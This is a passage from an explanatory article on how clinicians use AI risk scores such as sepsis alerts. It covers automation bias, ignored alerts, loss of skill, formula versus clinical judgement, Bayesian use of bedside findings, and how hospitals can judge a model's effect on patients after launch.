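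Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing who had received the errors. Scores averaged 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the chatbot, although this was optional. The physicians' course was not enough to keep the errors from affecting their judgement, but the trial included no untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

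The result may show only that wrong information from any source misleads doctors. The trial cannot rule this out, because no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. It also had no group working without advice, so the 14 points combine the harm from wrong advice with the other group's benefit from correct advice. The work of Vinas and colleagues suggests the problem is wider than AI. In an earlier version with members of the public, participants failed to correct the labels even though the researchers did not present them as an AI's work.

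For a hospital, though, it may not matter much whether software misleads doctors more than a colleague would, because a faulty model repeats the same kind of error for every clinician who treats a similar patient. A mistaken colleague misleads only the few people who ask him, and they can ask why he thinks so.

The results of a chatbot trial apply only partly to risk scores. Qazi's physicians chose whether to consult the chatbot, which proposed diagnoses in fluent prose, whereas a risk score usually appears unrequested, as a number with no reasoning attached. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that confident language makes automation bias more likely, but notes that the studies it covers did not test this directly. Ward staff also see the same model's false alerts week after week and may learn to discount them, while Qazi's physicians saw only six cases. The effect may therefore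 be much larger or smaller for a sepsis score. The more general finding, that doctors can follow AI's errors even when they know it makes mistakes and are free to ignore it, probably does apply to risk scores. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, raised physicians' scores by 7.6 points by showing them how accurate each recommendation was likely to be.

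### Reassurance from a low score

Most experiments show clinicians a wrong prediction, which tests for errors of commission better than for errors of omission. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing what clinicians do when a prediction is missing. In the study, 259 clinicians chose treatments for patients with respiratory failure, using cases drawn from real records. Each treated three patients without AI and then six with it. Half the clinicians saw all the AI's predictions, including the wrong ones. For the other half, the software withheld the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and showed the message "the model defers to you" instead.

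The table covers only the decisions for which the software had a prediction that it would withhold.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions stopped the extra unneeded treatment, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw wrong predictions. Yet every clinician in that group had ticked a box confirming that a hidden prediction could be positive or negative and that they should judge for themselves. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took a hidden prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, or that the predictions still on the screen drew attention away from the hidden ones.

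The share of missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision-support software and by only 2 points among those who had. Experience with such software may protect clinicians, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not design the study to compare the two groups. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness may explain some of the later errors.

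When a sepsis model on a ward gives no alert, the patient's score is below the threshold, which is some evidence against sepsis. In the Tufts hospitals, at a threshold of 25, about 1.5% of unflagged visits involved sepsis, compared with 3.3% of all visits. A nurse who knows nothing else about an unflagged patient is therefore right to be slightly reassured. But if she has just found the patient confused and breathing fast, the 1.5% no longer applies, because it is an average over hundreds of people, most of whom looked well.

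Evidence from real hospitals that clinicians neglect patients after a low score is limited. The most direct account is in *Experiences of current vital signs monitoring practices and views of wearable monitoring* (Areia, King and colleagues, 2021), which reports interviews with 15 nurses on a British surgical ward. One recalled warning colleagues that a patient was "not right" and being told, in effect, "his early warning score is zero he's fine". The patient then deteriorated. This is one nurse's memory, and the score was a simple points total based on vital signs, not a model fitted to past records. Still, it suggests a route to harm that the experiments do not test, in which a low score reassures the colleagues a worried bedside nurse asks for help.

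Other nurses seem to know the limits of such scores. Ede, Jeffs and colleagues (2019), in *A qualitative exploration of escalation of care in the acute ward setting*, observed 12 wards in one English hospital trust for 55 hours. Nurses often worried about patients whose scores had not triggered a response. On one ward, staff thought the patients most likely to deteriorate were two with bleeding from the gullet, although neither had a score high enough to trigger a response. These nurses could see which vital signs went into the score, so they knew what it left out. A nurse using a model with dozens of inputs may find it harder to know when to overrule it.

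### Ignored alerts and unused scores

Ede and colleagues also saw high scores that led to no action. One nurse did not know her patient had a high score, and others said the readings were usual for the patient. Nurses often did not call a doctor again if a raised score stayed the same. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2*, a study of a respiratory unit, found that such failures were common, but adds that nurses should use clinical judgement because some patients have a raised score even when stable.

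Doctors complain more about sepsis alerts. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* reports a survey of 80 trainee doctors in one American health system, which had both an alert and an "advisor", a tool to help doctors decide what to do next. About 53% found both unhelpful and 16% found both helpful. Of the 67 who found at least one unhelpful, 75% said the tools often flagged patients who clearly did not have sepsis, and 69% said the alert was redundant because septic patients already had the right orders. The second complaint fits the Michigan finding that version 1 of Epic's model mostly followed clinicians' own suspicions. Trainees may be right to dismiss redundant alerts. The survey measured opinions, so it does not show how many useful alerts they dismissed.

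Clinicians trust some systems. In *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, an interview study of the Sepsis Watch program, one clinician called the program "very good" at identifying septic patients. The hospital had created a nursing role to run it, so staff may have trusted the nurse as much as the software.

An accurate score can also fail because hardly anyone opens it. In *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*, Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues (2026) studied 76 patients in Berlin whose transplanted kidneys were failing. For half of them, doctors could see a model's estimate of the risk that the kidney would fail within a year. The researchers hoped this would prompt earlier conversations about dialysis or another transplant. The model had an AUROC of 0.92, but that figure is uncertain because only 10 patients lost their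 transplant during the study.

After a year, 39% of patients whose doctors had the score remembered such a conversation, compared with 40% of the others. One doctor reported using the score at every visit, and the rest used it at 30% of visits or fewer. They said that it didn't immediately affect treatment, that they lacked time, and that it sat on a separate tab and gave no alert. Many of these patients were ill enough for doctors to raise the subject anyway, so even a widely used score might have added little.

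Patients can be worse off when clinicians ignore a good score. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* describes a randomised trial in which ambulance dispatchers chose which low-priority patients to put first. Dispatchers picked the sickest patient 68.3% of the time with a risk score and 62.5% of the time without one. The score raised the odds of this choice by a factor of 1.28, a result on the edge of statistical significance. The researchers estimated afterwards that the factor would have been 1.56 if dispatchers had always followed the score. They also cite an earlier trial of software that alerted dispatchers to cardiac arrests. The software had no effect, apparently because dispatchers did not act on the alerts.

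Clinicians can over-rely on a model and ignore it on the same ward. A nurse who has learned to dismiss alerts may still feel reassured when none comes. Patients whom the model correctly flags then gain little, and those it misses may be worse off than they would be without the model.

### Loss of skill

A clinician who lets software make the first estimate gets less practice at making her own. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, a small interview study, cites a review suggesting that growing reliance on decision support could erode diagnostic skills. The study describes this as a long-term risk, and most of the physicians interviewed did not fear losing their autonomy.

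One study measured a related effect in practice, with image software instead of a risk score. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths that can become cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

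That figure does not transfer directly to risk scores. Colonoscopy has a measure of skill, the share of patients in whom a doctor finds a growth, but hospitals do not routinely record how well doctors and nurses estimate risk unaided, so a decline could go unnoticed. The effect would probably differ between staff who have always worked with a score and those who learned without one. One nurse whom Areia and colleagues interviewed had started work before early warning scores arrived. She thought they helped new colleagues organise their thoughts, because "red is bad green is good". A new nurse who learns only that rule will respond quickly to a high score but may not learn to recognise a sick patient whose score is low.

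## Combining the score with individual assessment

A doctor who knows that a wrong score can mislead her may want to follow her own judgement whenever the two differ. Whether this protects her patients depends on how accurate her judgement is compared with the score. Psychologists and sociologists have collected evidence on this since the 1920s.

### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl concluded that formulas predict at least as well as experts when both have the same information and only a few outcomes are possible. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, describes the earliest study that Meehl found. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about prisoners in Illinois, such as age and type of offence, scored each one 0 or 1, and added up the points. The predictions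 based on these totals were correct for 86% of the men classed as unlikely to break parole and 51% of those classed as likely to. One prison psychiatrist was correct for 85% and 30%, and another for 80% and 51%, although both could answer "uncertain" in hard cases.

Later studies mostly agree. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, compared the two methods on 136 predictions about health and behaviour. Formulas were at least five percentage points more accurate in 46%, about level in 48%, and clearly worse in fewer than 6%. A 2006 meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues covered 48 predictions in mental health. Formulas did better in 52%, clinicians did better in 10%, and there was no real difference in 38%.

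Recht argues that formulas win almost by definition once people agree to judge predictions by their average accuracy. Take 100 patients with identical records, 20 of whom develop sepsis. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average of

(p − y)²

where p is the predicted risk and y is 1 for a patient who develops sepsis and 0 for one who does not. Lower is better. A formula that predicts 20% for all 100 patients gets 0.16. A doctor who follows her instinct, and predicts 10% for half of them and 30% for the other half with no real basis for telling them apart, gets 0.17. But if she has noticed something that is missing from the records, and the two halves really do have risks of 10% and 30%, she gets 0.15 and beats the formula.

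The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill argued in 1952 that if statistics could not apply to a unique patient, as clinicians sometimes object, doctors could not learn from their own past patients either. Recht accepts this but points out that the formula has an advantage only when future patients resemble past ones and the question has a short list of possible answers. Whether a patient will have sepsis by tonight is that kind of question, but what is wrong with a patient is not.

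### Evidence from medicine

Much of the research in these meta-analyses comes from outside general medicine. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covered only medical diagnosis, such as finding blood clots, fractures and throat infections. It found 31 studies that applied a rule and a clinician's judgement to the same patients, with 46 comparisons in total. Rules and clinicians missed a similar share of diagnoses in 36 comparisons (78%). Rules missed more in eight and fewer in two, and in those two they also produced more false positives.

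Many of the differences between clinicians and scores came from the thresholds they used. In one study of 8,138 emergency patients with a suspected blood clot in the lung, clinicians found 71% of the clots and cleared 67% of the patients. A checklist called the PERC rule found 96% of the clots but cleared only 24% of the patients. The checklist missed fewer clots because it sent far more patients for tests, as a sepsis model would with a lower threshold.

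Most of these studies had a high or unclear risk of bias. In many, researchers worked out the rule's result afterwards and may have known who had the disease, which would favour the rule. Clinicians often filled in a structured form, which may have made them more accurate than usual. Most of the rules were also short and old. A modern risk model with hundreds of inputs may do better, but a hospital cannot assume that the model is more accurate than its staff without comparing them.

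### Testing for heart attacks

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) used such a model to look for doctors' mistakes in 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors had to decide whom to test for a blocked coronary artery, either with a stress test or by passing an instrument into the arteries. The researchers trained the model on part of the data to predict which tests would find a blockage that doctors then treated, and examined what happened to the remaining patients.

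Doctors tested many people who were very unlikely to benefit. About 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000, a common limit for good value, per year of life gained. The average for all tests was about $90,000, so a hospital that looked only at the average would have missed the problem.

Doctors also missed people who needed a test. They tested only 38% of the patients in the highest-risk group. A high score does not prove that the other 62% needed testing, because a doctor may have information that the model lacks. The researchers therefore checked whether untested patients had a serious heart problem or died within 30 days. Guidelines suggest considering a test when that risk reaches 2%. The rate was 4.3% among high-risk patients who did not get an electrocardiogram, a cheap test that doctors order when they even slightly suspect heart trouble.

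More evidence comes from chance differences between shifts, as patients seen by some triage teams were more likely to get a test than patients seen by others. High-risk patients who happened to arrive on the shifts that tested most were about a third less likely to die in the following year, a difference of about 2.5 percentage points. Patients as a whole did no better on those shifts. This was not a randomised trial, and it does not cover patients whom no shift would have tested, but it is strong evidence that doctors were overlooking some people at real risk.

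The model that best predicted doctors' testing decisions used 49 variables, while predicting the test results took 224. Doctors weighed most of the facts they used fairly well, but they gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain and ignored many weak clues that together mattered a good deal. A risk score can help because software can combine all 224 variables for every patient, which a busy doctor cannot do.

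### The broken leg

Meehl recognised that a person sometimes knows a decisive fact that a formula does not include. In his example, a formula gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should put the chance near zero.

The emergency department data show that doctors often have relevant information that a model lacks. The model implied that testing all the high-risk untested patients would find about ten times as many blockages as doctors had found, which is implausible. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer added electrocardiogram readings, which the doctors had seen but the model had not used, the predicted risk fell for all the highest-risk untested patients who had a reading. Doctors had good reasons not to test many of these patients, so a hospital that tested everyone with a high score would have wasted many tests.

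The usual reply is that clinicians make too many exceptions. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued in *Science* in 1989 that clinicians who are free to override a formula are wrong more often than right when they do. Suppose the formula is right about Professor Glotz on 90 of 100 Fridays. On four of the other ten, he stays at home because of an obstacle as plain as a broken leg. An observer who overrides the formula only on those four Fridays is right 94 times. A second observer overrides it on those four and on ten more, when the professor looked tired or it was raining, and is right about one of the ten. She corrects five of the formula's errors but adds nine, so she is right 86 times, fewer than the formula alone.

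Meehl thought that when a clinician departs from the formula because she believes a patient is different, someone should check how often her past exceptions were right. He thought that clinicians whose exceptions did worse than the formula should stop making them.

Individual assessment is not always safer than a score. A clinician who has the same facts as the model, but departs from its score on a general feeling, will on average do no better and may do worse. She can improve on the score when she knows a specific fact that the model lacks. She can only find such facts by examining the patient, so the research on formulas is no reason to skip the examination.

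In the cinema example, an override is worth making only if it is right more than half the time, because the two possible mistakes are equally bad. In sepsis, missing a case is much worse than a false alert. A hospital that would accept 20 false alerts to find one septic patient should want a nurse to check anyone whose risk is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. If she checks unflagged patients because something worries her, she can be wrong far more often than right and still do more good than harm. Dismissing an alert is riskier, because she would need to be confident that the patient's risk is below 5%. Clinicians should therefore need much less reason to check a patient the model did not flag than to ignore one it did.

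### Adding a bedside finding to the score

At its middle threshold, the model in the invented hospital leaves 900 patients unflagged, 16 of whom have sepsis, so an unflagged patient's risk is about 1.8%. Suppose a nurse finds that one of these patients has become confused, that the model does not use confusion, and that new confusion is ten times as common in septic patients as in others. The rule for combining the two facts is

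odds after the finding = odds before × how many times as common the finding is in septic patients

Of the 900 patients the software did not flag, 16 have sepsis, so the odds of sepsis are 16 to 884. If half the septic patients are confused and 5% of the others are, confusion multiplies those odds by ten, to 160 to 884, which is a risk of about 15%. Counting patients gives the same result, because 8 septic patients and about 44 others would be confused, and 8 out of 52 is 15%. The nurse should call a doctor about a confused patient, even though the software gave no alert.

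Few single findings are that informative, but a weaker one may be enough. A finding three times as common in septic patients as in other patients raises the risk from 1.8% to about 5%, roughly the level at which a further check becomes worthwhile.

The calculation fails if the model already uses the finding. Suppose that fast breathing, like confusion, affects half the hospital's septic patients and 5% of the others, but the model uses the breathing rate. It will already have flagged most septic patients who breathe fast, and those it left unflagged had otherwise reassuring readings.

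| Finding in an unflagged patient | Septic patients with the finding | Other patients with the finding | Actual risk of sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| New confusion, which the model does not use | 8 of 16 | 44 of 884 | 15% |
| Fast breathing, which the model uses | 2 of 16 | 32 of 884 | 6% |

A nurse who multiplied the odds by ten for fast breathing would also get 15%, but she would be counting the same evidence twice, and the true figure is 6%. The score may also partly reflect confusion, since confusion often accompanies low blood pressure or low oxygen, which most sepsis models use. The 15% for confusion is right only if, among patients the model left unflagged, confusion is ten times as common in those with sepsis as in those without. In practice the true figure will often fall between the two rows.

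If the model last received a breathing rate at 8:00 and the nurse counts a much faster one at 10:00, her reading is new evidence even though breathing rate is one of the model's inputs. She should enter it at once so the software can recalculate the score, but she should act on it without waiting for the result.

The same arithmetic shows why an alert is hard to dismiss. A flagged patient in this hospital has a 24% risk of sepsis. To bring that risk below 5%, a reassuring finding would have to be more than six times as common in patients without sepsis as in patients with it. A normal temperature would not come close, because many septic patients have one.

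### What to do at the bedside

A clinician should assess the patient before looking at the score whenever she can, so that she compares her own judgement with the score instead of starting from the score and adjusting it. A surgeon seeing a patient in the clinic can easily write down her own estimate before opening the calculator. A nurse called to the bed by an alert cannot do this, but she can still take the history and examine the patient as she would have without the alert, and ask what else could explain the readings.

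A clinician also needs to know what the score omits. A short list on the screen could show that the model uses vital signs, blood tests and age, but not the patient's appearance, what the family says or anything in the doctors' free-text notes. It should also give the time of the latest readings. Without the list, she cannot tell whether a fact that seems to justify overriding the score is one the model has already counted.

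If a clinician's estimate and the score disagree, she should look for the reason. She should stay close to her own estimate if it rests on information the model lacks, such as a daughter's report that her father is suddenly confused. She should move towards the score if her estimate rests on age and a fast pulse, which the model already accounts for using data from thousands of past patients.

When a doctor's own estimate of a patient's risk differs from the score, she should ask what result would change her decision before ordering anything. She does not need to settle the disagreement if she would order a blood culture whether the risk is 10% or 30%. But if she would give antibiotics at 30% and wait at 10%, she needs to settle it, and can look for the fact or test most likely to show which estimate is closer.

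When a nurse overrides the score, she should briefly record why, such as "new confusion, not in model" or "fast pulse since salbutamol", an asthma drug that speeds up the heart. The next shift can then see what she noticed, and the note may matter if a patient or family later sues. The notes also let the hospital keep Meehl's count of how often overrides are right. If nurses call a doctor to 50 unflagged patients and five turn out to have sepsis, the rate is 10%, well above the 1.8% for all unflagged patients, so the nurses are noticing signs the score misses. If the same reason keeps appearing, the developers can consider adding it to the model.

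Such a count can be unfair to good clinicians, however, because early antibiotics can prevent the sepsis that would have confirmed their judgment. Someone has to read the charts before judging those clinicians' decisions.

The absence of a sepsis alert does not rule out sepsis, since the software may have missed the patient, muted a repeat alert or lacked a blood count. Staff should therefore not cite "no sepsis alert" in a handover as a reason for confidence. A nurse who is worried about a patient should say why, whatever the score.

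Trials have not yet shown how much patients benefit when doctors combine a prediction rule with their own judgement. Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic review of the effects of care*, found 27 randomised trials comparing diagnosis with and without such a rule. Most had a high or uncertain risk of bias, and most measured doctors' decisions rather than patients' outcomes.

### What the software can do

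Hospitals can build parts of this procedure into their software instead of relying on tired staff to remember it. Some designs have stronger evidence than others.

Software could hide the score until the clinician has entered her own estimate. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this order in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to give their own reading first took no longer, but were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague. Judging first makes people more independent, which helps only if their judgement or extra information is good. It suits a few important decisions, such as whether to operate, better than a sepsis score that changes every 15 minutes.

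Colour-coded confidence signals have better evidence. In the trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in using AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test. Beside each recommendation, they saw a number and a red, amber or green light showing how likely it was to be right. The researchers got these ratings by averaging the judgements of three language models from other families. Blinded reviewers scored the reasoning of physicians who saw this information 7.6 percentage points higher than the others' (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

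The true benefit could therefore be small, and the trial cannot show whether the general warning or the coloured light produced it. It also tested written advice about a diagnosis, not a risk score. A hospital cannot easily copy the method for a sepsis model, because a second model trained on the same records may make the same mistakes. The hospital could instead mark scores it has reason to distrust, such as those for patients without a recent blood count. The colour should show how reliable the score is, not how ill the patient is, because a nurse may take a green light beside a low score as permission to move on to the next patient.

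Explanations have helped less than hoped so far. In the experiment by Jabbour and her colleagues, heatmaps recovered only a small part of the accuracy that clinicians lost to biased predictions. The form of the explanation matters, though. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which radiologists made the best use of a language model when it set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a format more familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow wrong advice. One possible reason is that readers can check each step of the reasoning against the patient, which a list doesn't let them do. For a risk score, the nearest equivalent would be to show the readings that raised it and when staff took them.

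A default determines what happens if nobody intervenes. Direct evidence on defaults for risk scores is scarce, but rules that specify an action can change what doctors do. Sanders and her co-authors mention a randomised trial of the Ottawa ankle rules, which tell doctors when an injured ankle needs an X-ray. Doctors who decided for themselves X-rayed 99.6% of patients, and the rules reduced this to 79%. The choice of action matters more when a model is often wrong. If every alert in the invented hospital started antibiotics unless a doctor cancelled them, 76 of the 100 flagged patients would by default get drugs they did not need. If every alert instead ordered a fresh set of vital signs and a nurse's examination, those 76 errors would take up some nursing time. A sensible default therefore starts an assessment and leaves treatment decisions to whoever does the assessment.

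### A score without an instruction

Someone must also be responsible for acting on the score. Interviews at Singapore General Hospital show what happens when this is unclear. Since 2023, the hospital has used a model called CARES-ML to estimate surgical patients' risk of dying within 30 days and of needing more than 24 hours in intensive care. Thai and Lum (2026) interviewed 27 nurses and other clinicians who had used it in the clinic for patients awaiting surgery.

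The staff thought CARES-ML was promising for ambiguous cases but saw little use for it in routine ones. They had no clear guidance on how to respond to a given level of risk, so many treated looking it up as a task to complete rather than as part of the patient's care. They could not see what went into the score and had little evidence that it improved outcomes. Training was inconsistent, and the display scattered information across the screen. Because roles were unclear and junior staff deferred to senior staff, no one felt responsible for acting on the score.

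It may have added little partly because of its inputs. According to Singapore General Hospital's *SGH deploys prediction-based AI tool to better assess patient's surgery risk* (2023), the model uses the patient's medical history, test results and physical status classification, which is a clinician's grading of how ill the patient is. A high score may therefore partly repeat what the anaesthetist has already concluded, so she should not count it as a fully independent second opinion. The hospital also reported a prediction accuracy of over 90%, but this is weak evidence because few surgical patients die within 30 days.

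Thai and Lum recommend clear instructions, a named role for each task, consistent training and a better fit with the clinic's work. For a surgical score, an instruction might be that the clinic nurse tells the anaesthetist about every patient above a certain risk, and the anaesthetist then either books an intensive care bed or records why the patient does not need one. This gives each of them a task and leaves the judgement with the person who has examined the patient. It is still uncertain whether this would help patients. SingHealth's *Impact of Machine Learning-based Clinician Decision Support Algorithms in Perioperative Care* registers a randomised trial that compares patients whose clinicians can see the CARES risk level with patients whose clinicians cannot.

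## Watching for harm once the model is in use

When clinicians act on a risk score, they change what happens to their patients. A hospital that later checks the model against its records is therefore using outcomes the model influenced. The model's measured accuracy can rise while more patients die, or fall sharply because staff are saving the patients it flags.

### Predictions that make themselves come true

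Suppose a hospital gives a burdensome treatment to all 200 patients with an advanced cancer. A model then divides them into 100 with a good outlook and 100 with a poor one. Of the patients with a poor outlook, 30 would survive the year if treated and 5 if not. Doctors see the scores, decide that treatment is futile for this group, and stop giving it to them.

| | Everyone treated | Treatment withheld from the poor-outlook group |
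|---|---|---|
| Survivors among 100 poor-outlook patients | 30 | 5 |
| Survivors among 100 good-outlook patients | 80 | 80 |
| Deaths in total | 90 | 115 |
| Share of poor-outlook patients who die | 70% | 95% |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.88 |

Of the 100 patients a doctor did not treat, 95 died, as their risk scores had led her to expect. Treatment would have saved 25 of them, but their deaths make the model look more accurate, and she cannot tell from the charts which 25 would have lived.

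van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that this can happen even in a very simple setting. In their own example, a cancer centre reserves palliative radiotherapy for the patients it expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, but fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiation. The centre ends up treating the patients who gain least, and the gap in survival that the model predicted grows wider.

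The proof covers one yes-or-no characteristic and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. Simulations with ordinary treatment effects gave the same result, and in some the AUROC rose by more than 0.1. These results show that the problem can occur, but they don't show that it is common. It is most likely where a bad prognosis leads staff to do less, as when a model prompts end-of-life conversations.

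Checking the model's calibration would give some warning. If the model had predicted a 70% risk of death for the poor-outlook group, the hospital would notice that 95% were dying. But it might conclude that the model had underestimated the risk and refit it to predict 95%. The refitted model would match the records, and doctors would have even more reason to withhold treatment.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model was well calibrated on the old records and stays so after launch, using it has not changed the outcomes it predicts. Either doctors treated patients as before, or the changes they made had no effect. A hospital that hopes its model will help patients should expect the predictions to become less accurate.

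### Success that looks like failure

Another invented model flags 100 of 1,000 ward patients as likely to deteriorate. Without alerts, 40 of the flagged patients and 20 of the others would deteriorate. Staff respond to the alerts and prevent 30 of the 40 cases. The positive predictive value drops from 40% to 10%, sensitivity from 67% to 33%, and the AUROC, calculated from this one threshold, from 0.80 to 0.62. A committee that monitored only accuracy might switch off the model even though it had halved the number of deteriorations, from 60 to 30.

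Retraining could do the same damage less visibly. In the new records, patients like those flagged deteriorate only 10% of the time, so a refitted model estimates their risk at 10%. If the alert threshold is 20%, the alerts stop, staff no longer come early, and the number of these patients who deteriorate returns to 40. Treatment also hid the risk for asthma patients in the pneumonia data, but here the hospital's own model prompted the treatment.

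A hospital can avoid this by retraining on patients whose clinicians did not see the score. If it has no such patients, it can build a model that estimates the risk under a specified treatment, as van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend. Building that model requires reliable records of who was treated and why.

A hospital therefore learns little from a change in accuracy unless it knows how care has changed. In the simple setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, if nobody used to get a treatment, a fall in AUROC is a sign of benefit when high-risk patients now get it and of harm when only patients with a good outlook do. Hospitals rarely treated everyone or no one before they used a model, so these rules can guide interpretation but are not a test.

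However, a model that looks inaccurate in use has not always helped prevent the harm it predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that Epic's sepsis model might have performed poorly in the first Michigan study partly because its use helped patients. The later Michigan study gives a more convincing explanation. It found that the model did no better than chance before clinicians had ordered a test or treatment for sepsis.

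### Before-and-after studies

A model's accuracy can be misleading, so a hospital has to look at what happens to patients. The simplest method is to compare patient outcomes before and after the model's launch.

*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a preprint, evaluates the impact of Epic's sepsis model in one health system. It covers 86,884 hospital encounters between June 2023 and August 2024, before clinicians could see the model, and 14,254 in the four months afterwards. The researchers trained models on the earlier encounters to estimate what would have happened to the later patients without the sepsis model.

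| Outcome after launch | Expected without the tool | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 1.82% | 1.21% |
| Prolonged stay | 7.95% | 5.56% |
| Antibiotic use | 47.04% | 43.52% |
| Harm from overtreatment | 41.68% | 37.72% |

The study also found no evidence of more harm from delayed treatment. Few evaluations try to measure both harms.

The estimated benefit is surprisingly large, though. The difference in deaths is about 87 patients in four months. If 7% of the patients had sepsis, as at Michigan, the tool would have had to save one in eleven of about 1,000 sepsis patients, beyond those clinicians would have saved anyway. It would also have had to prevent about 340 prolonged stays.

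The expected figures come from a model of how the hospital worked in 2023 and 2024, so any other improvement in late 2024 would make the tool look more effective than it was. The later patients may also have been less ill in ways the records do not capture. The fall in antibiotic use fits that explanation, although it could also reflect more selective prescribing.

In a larger effort at RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey health system, the Epic Deterioration Index rescored patients every 15 minutes. When a score passed 60, the software notified the hospital's rapid response team, critical care staff who come to the ward. Thomas Nahass and colleagues published the results in NEJM AI in July 2026. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports that the software sent no alert for patients who were already getting intensive or comfort care,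 or who had triggered a rapid response or sepsis alert in the previous six hours.

The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals. According to RWJBarnabas Health (2026), deaths among them fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. When adjusted for patients' risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. Without adjustment, they were about 24% lower, so roughly a quarter of the apparent improvement came from differences between the patients.

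The way the study chose its patients could explain some of the remaining drop in the death rate. It counted only patients whose scores put them in the high-risk group. If nurses began to measure vital signs more often after launch, more patients with a brief bad reading might have been placed in that group. Before launch, 231 of every 1,000 high-risk patients died. Adding 240 patients who all survived would lower the death rate from 23.1% to 18.6% without saving anyone. Risk adjustment should remove part of this effect, and a hospital can check for it by seeing whether the number of high-risk patients jumped at launch.

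The researchers reasonably credit the whole programme, including staff education and the automatic calls, rather than the score alone. A hospital that buys the same index but only displays it in the chart therefore cannot expect the same result.

### Choosing a fair comparison

Comparing patients from the same period avoids the problem of changes over time, but the groups need to be otherwise alike. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* describes a one-year trial in which 2,906 of 35,627 ward admissions triggered an alert. Clinicians reassessed or treated 1,409 of these patients within 24 hours, and 1.06% of them had a cardiac arrest on the ward. The other 1,497 formed the "usual care" group, and 2.07% of them had a cardiac arrest on the ward.

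The comparison is biased because clinicians' responses determined which group each patient was in. A patient who arrests half an hour after the alert, before anyone arrives, counts as usual care. The percentages correspond to about 15 arrests in one group and 31 in the usual-care group. If eight of those 31 patients arrested before a clinician could reach them, moving them to the other group would make the rates 1.6% and 1.5%. Adjusting for age or illness does not remove this bias, because it comes from the timing.

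A better method, called a regression discontinuity design, compares patients just above and just below the alert threshold. These patients are almost equally ill, but only those above the threshold get an alert, so if outcomes change abruptly there, the alert is the most likely reason. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used this design in a study of 9,938 patients on four general medicine units of one academic hospital, where a Deterioration Index score above a set level prompted nurses and doctors to confer. The combined rate of rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alert.

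This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but it applies only to patients near the threshold. It doesn't show whether the absence of an alert harms patients with very low scores. The combined outcome is also hard to interpret, because it counts fewer rapid response calls as a benefit, whereas the RWJBarnabas system was meant to work partly through more calls. A team that confers because of an alert may not need to make the call. Hospitals should therefore report deaths and arrests separately from the calls.

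### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, clinicians are chosen at random to get the score. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomising groups of clinicians or whole wards, because a nurse who has seen alerts for half her patients may treat the other half differently.

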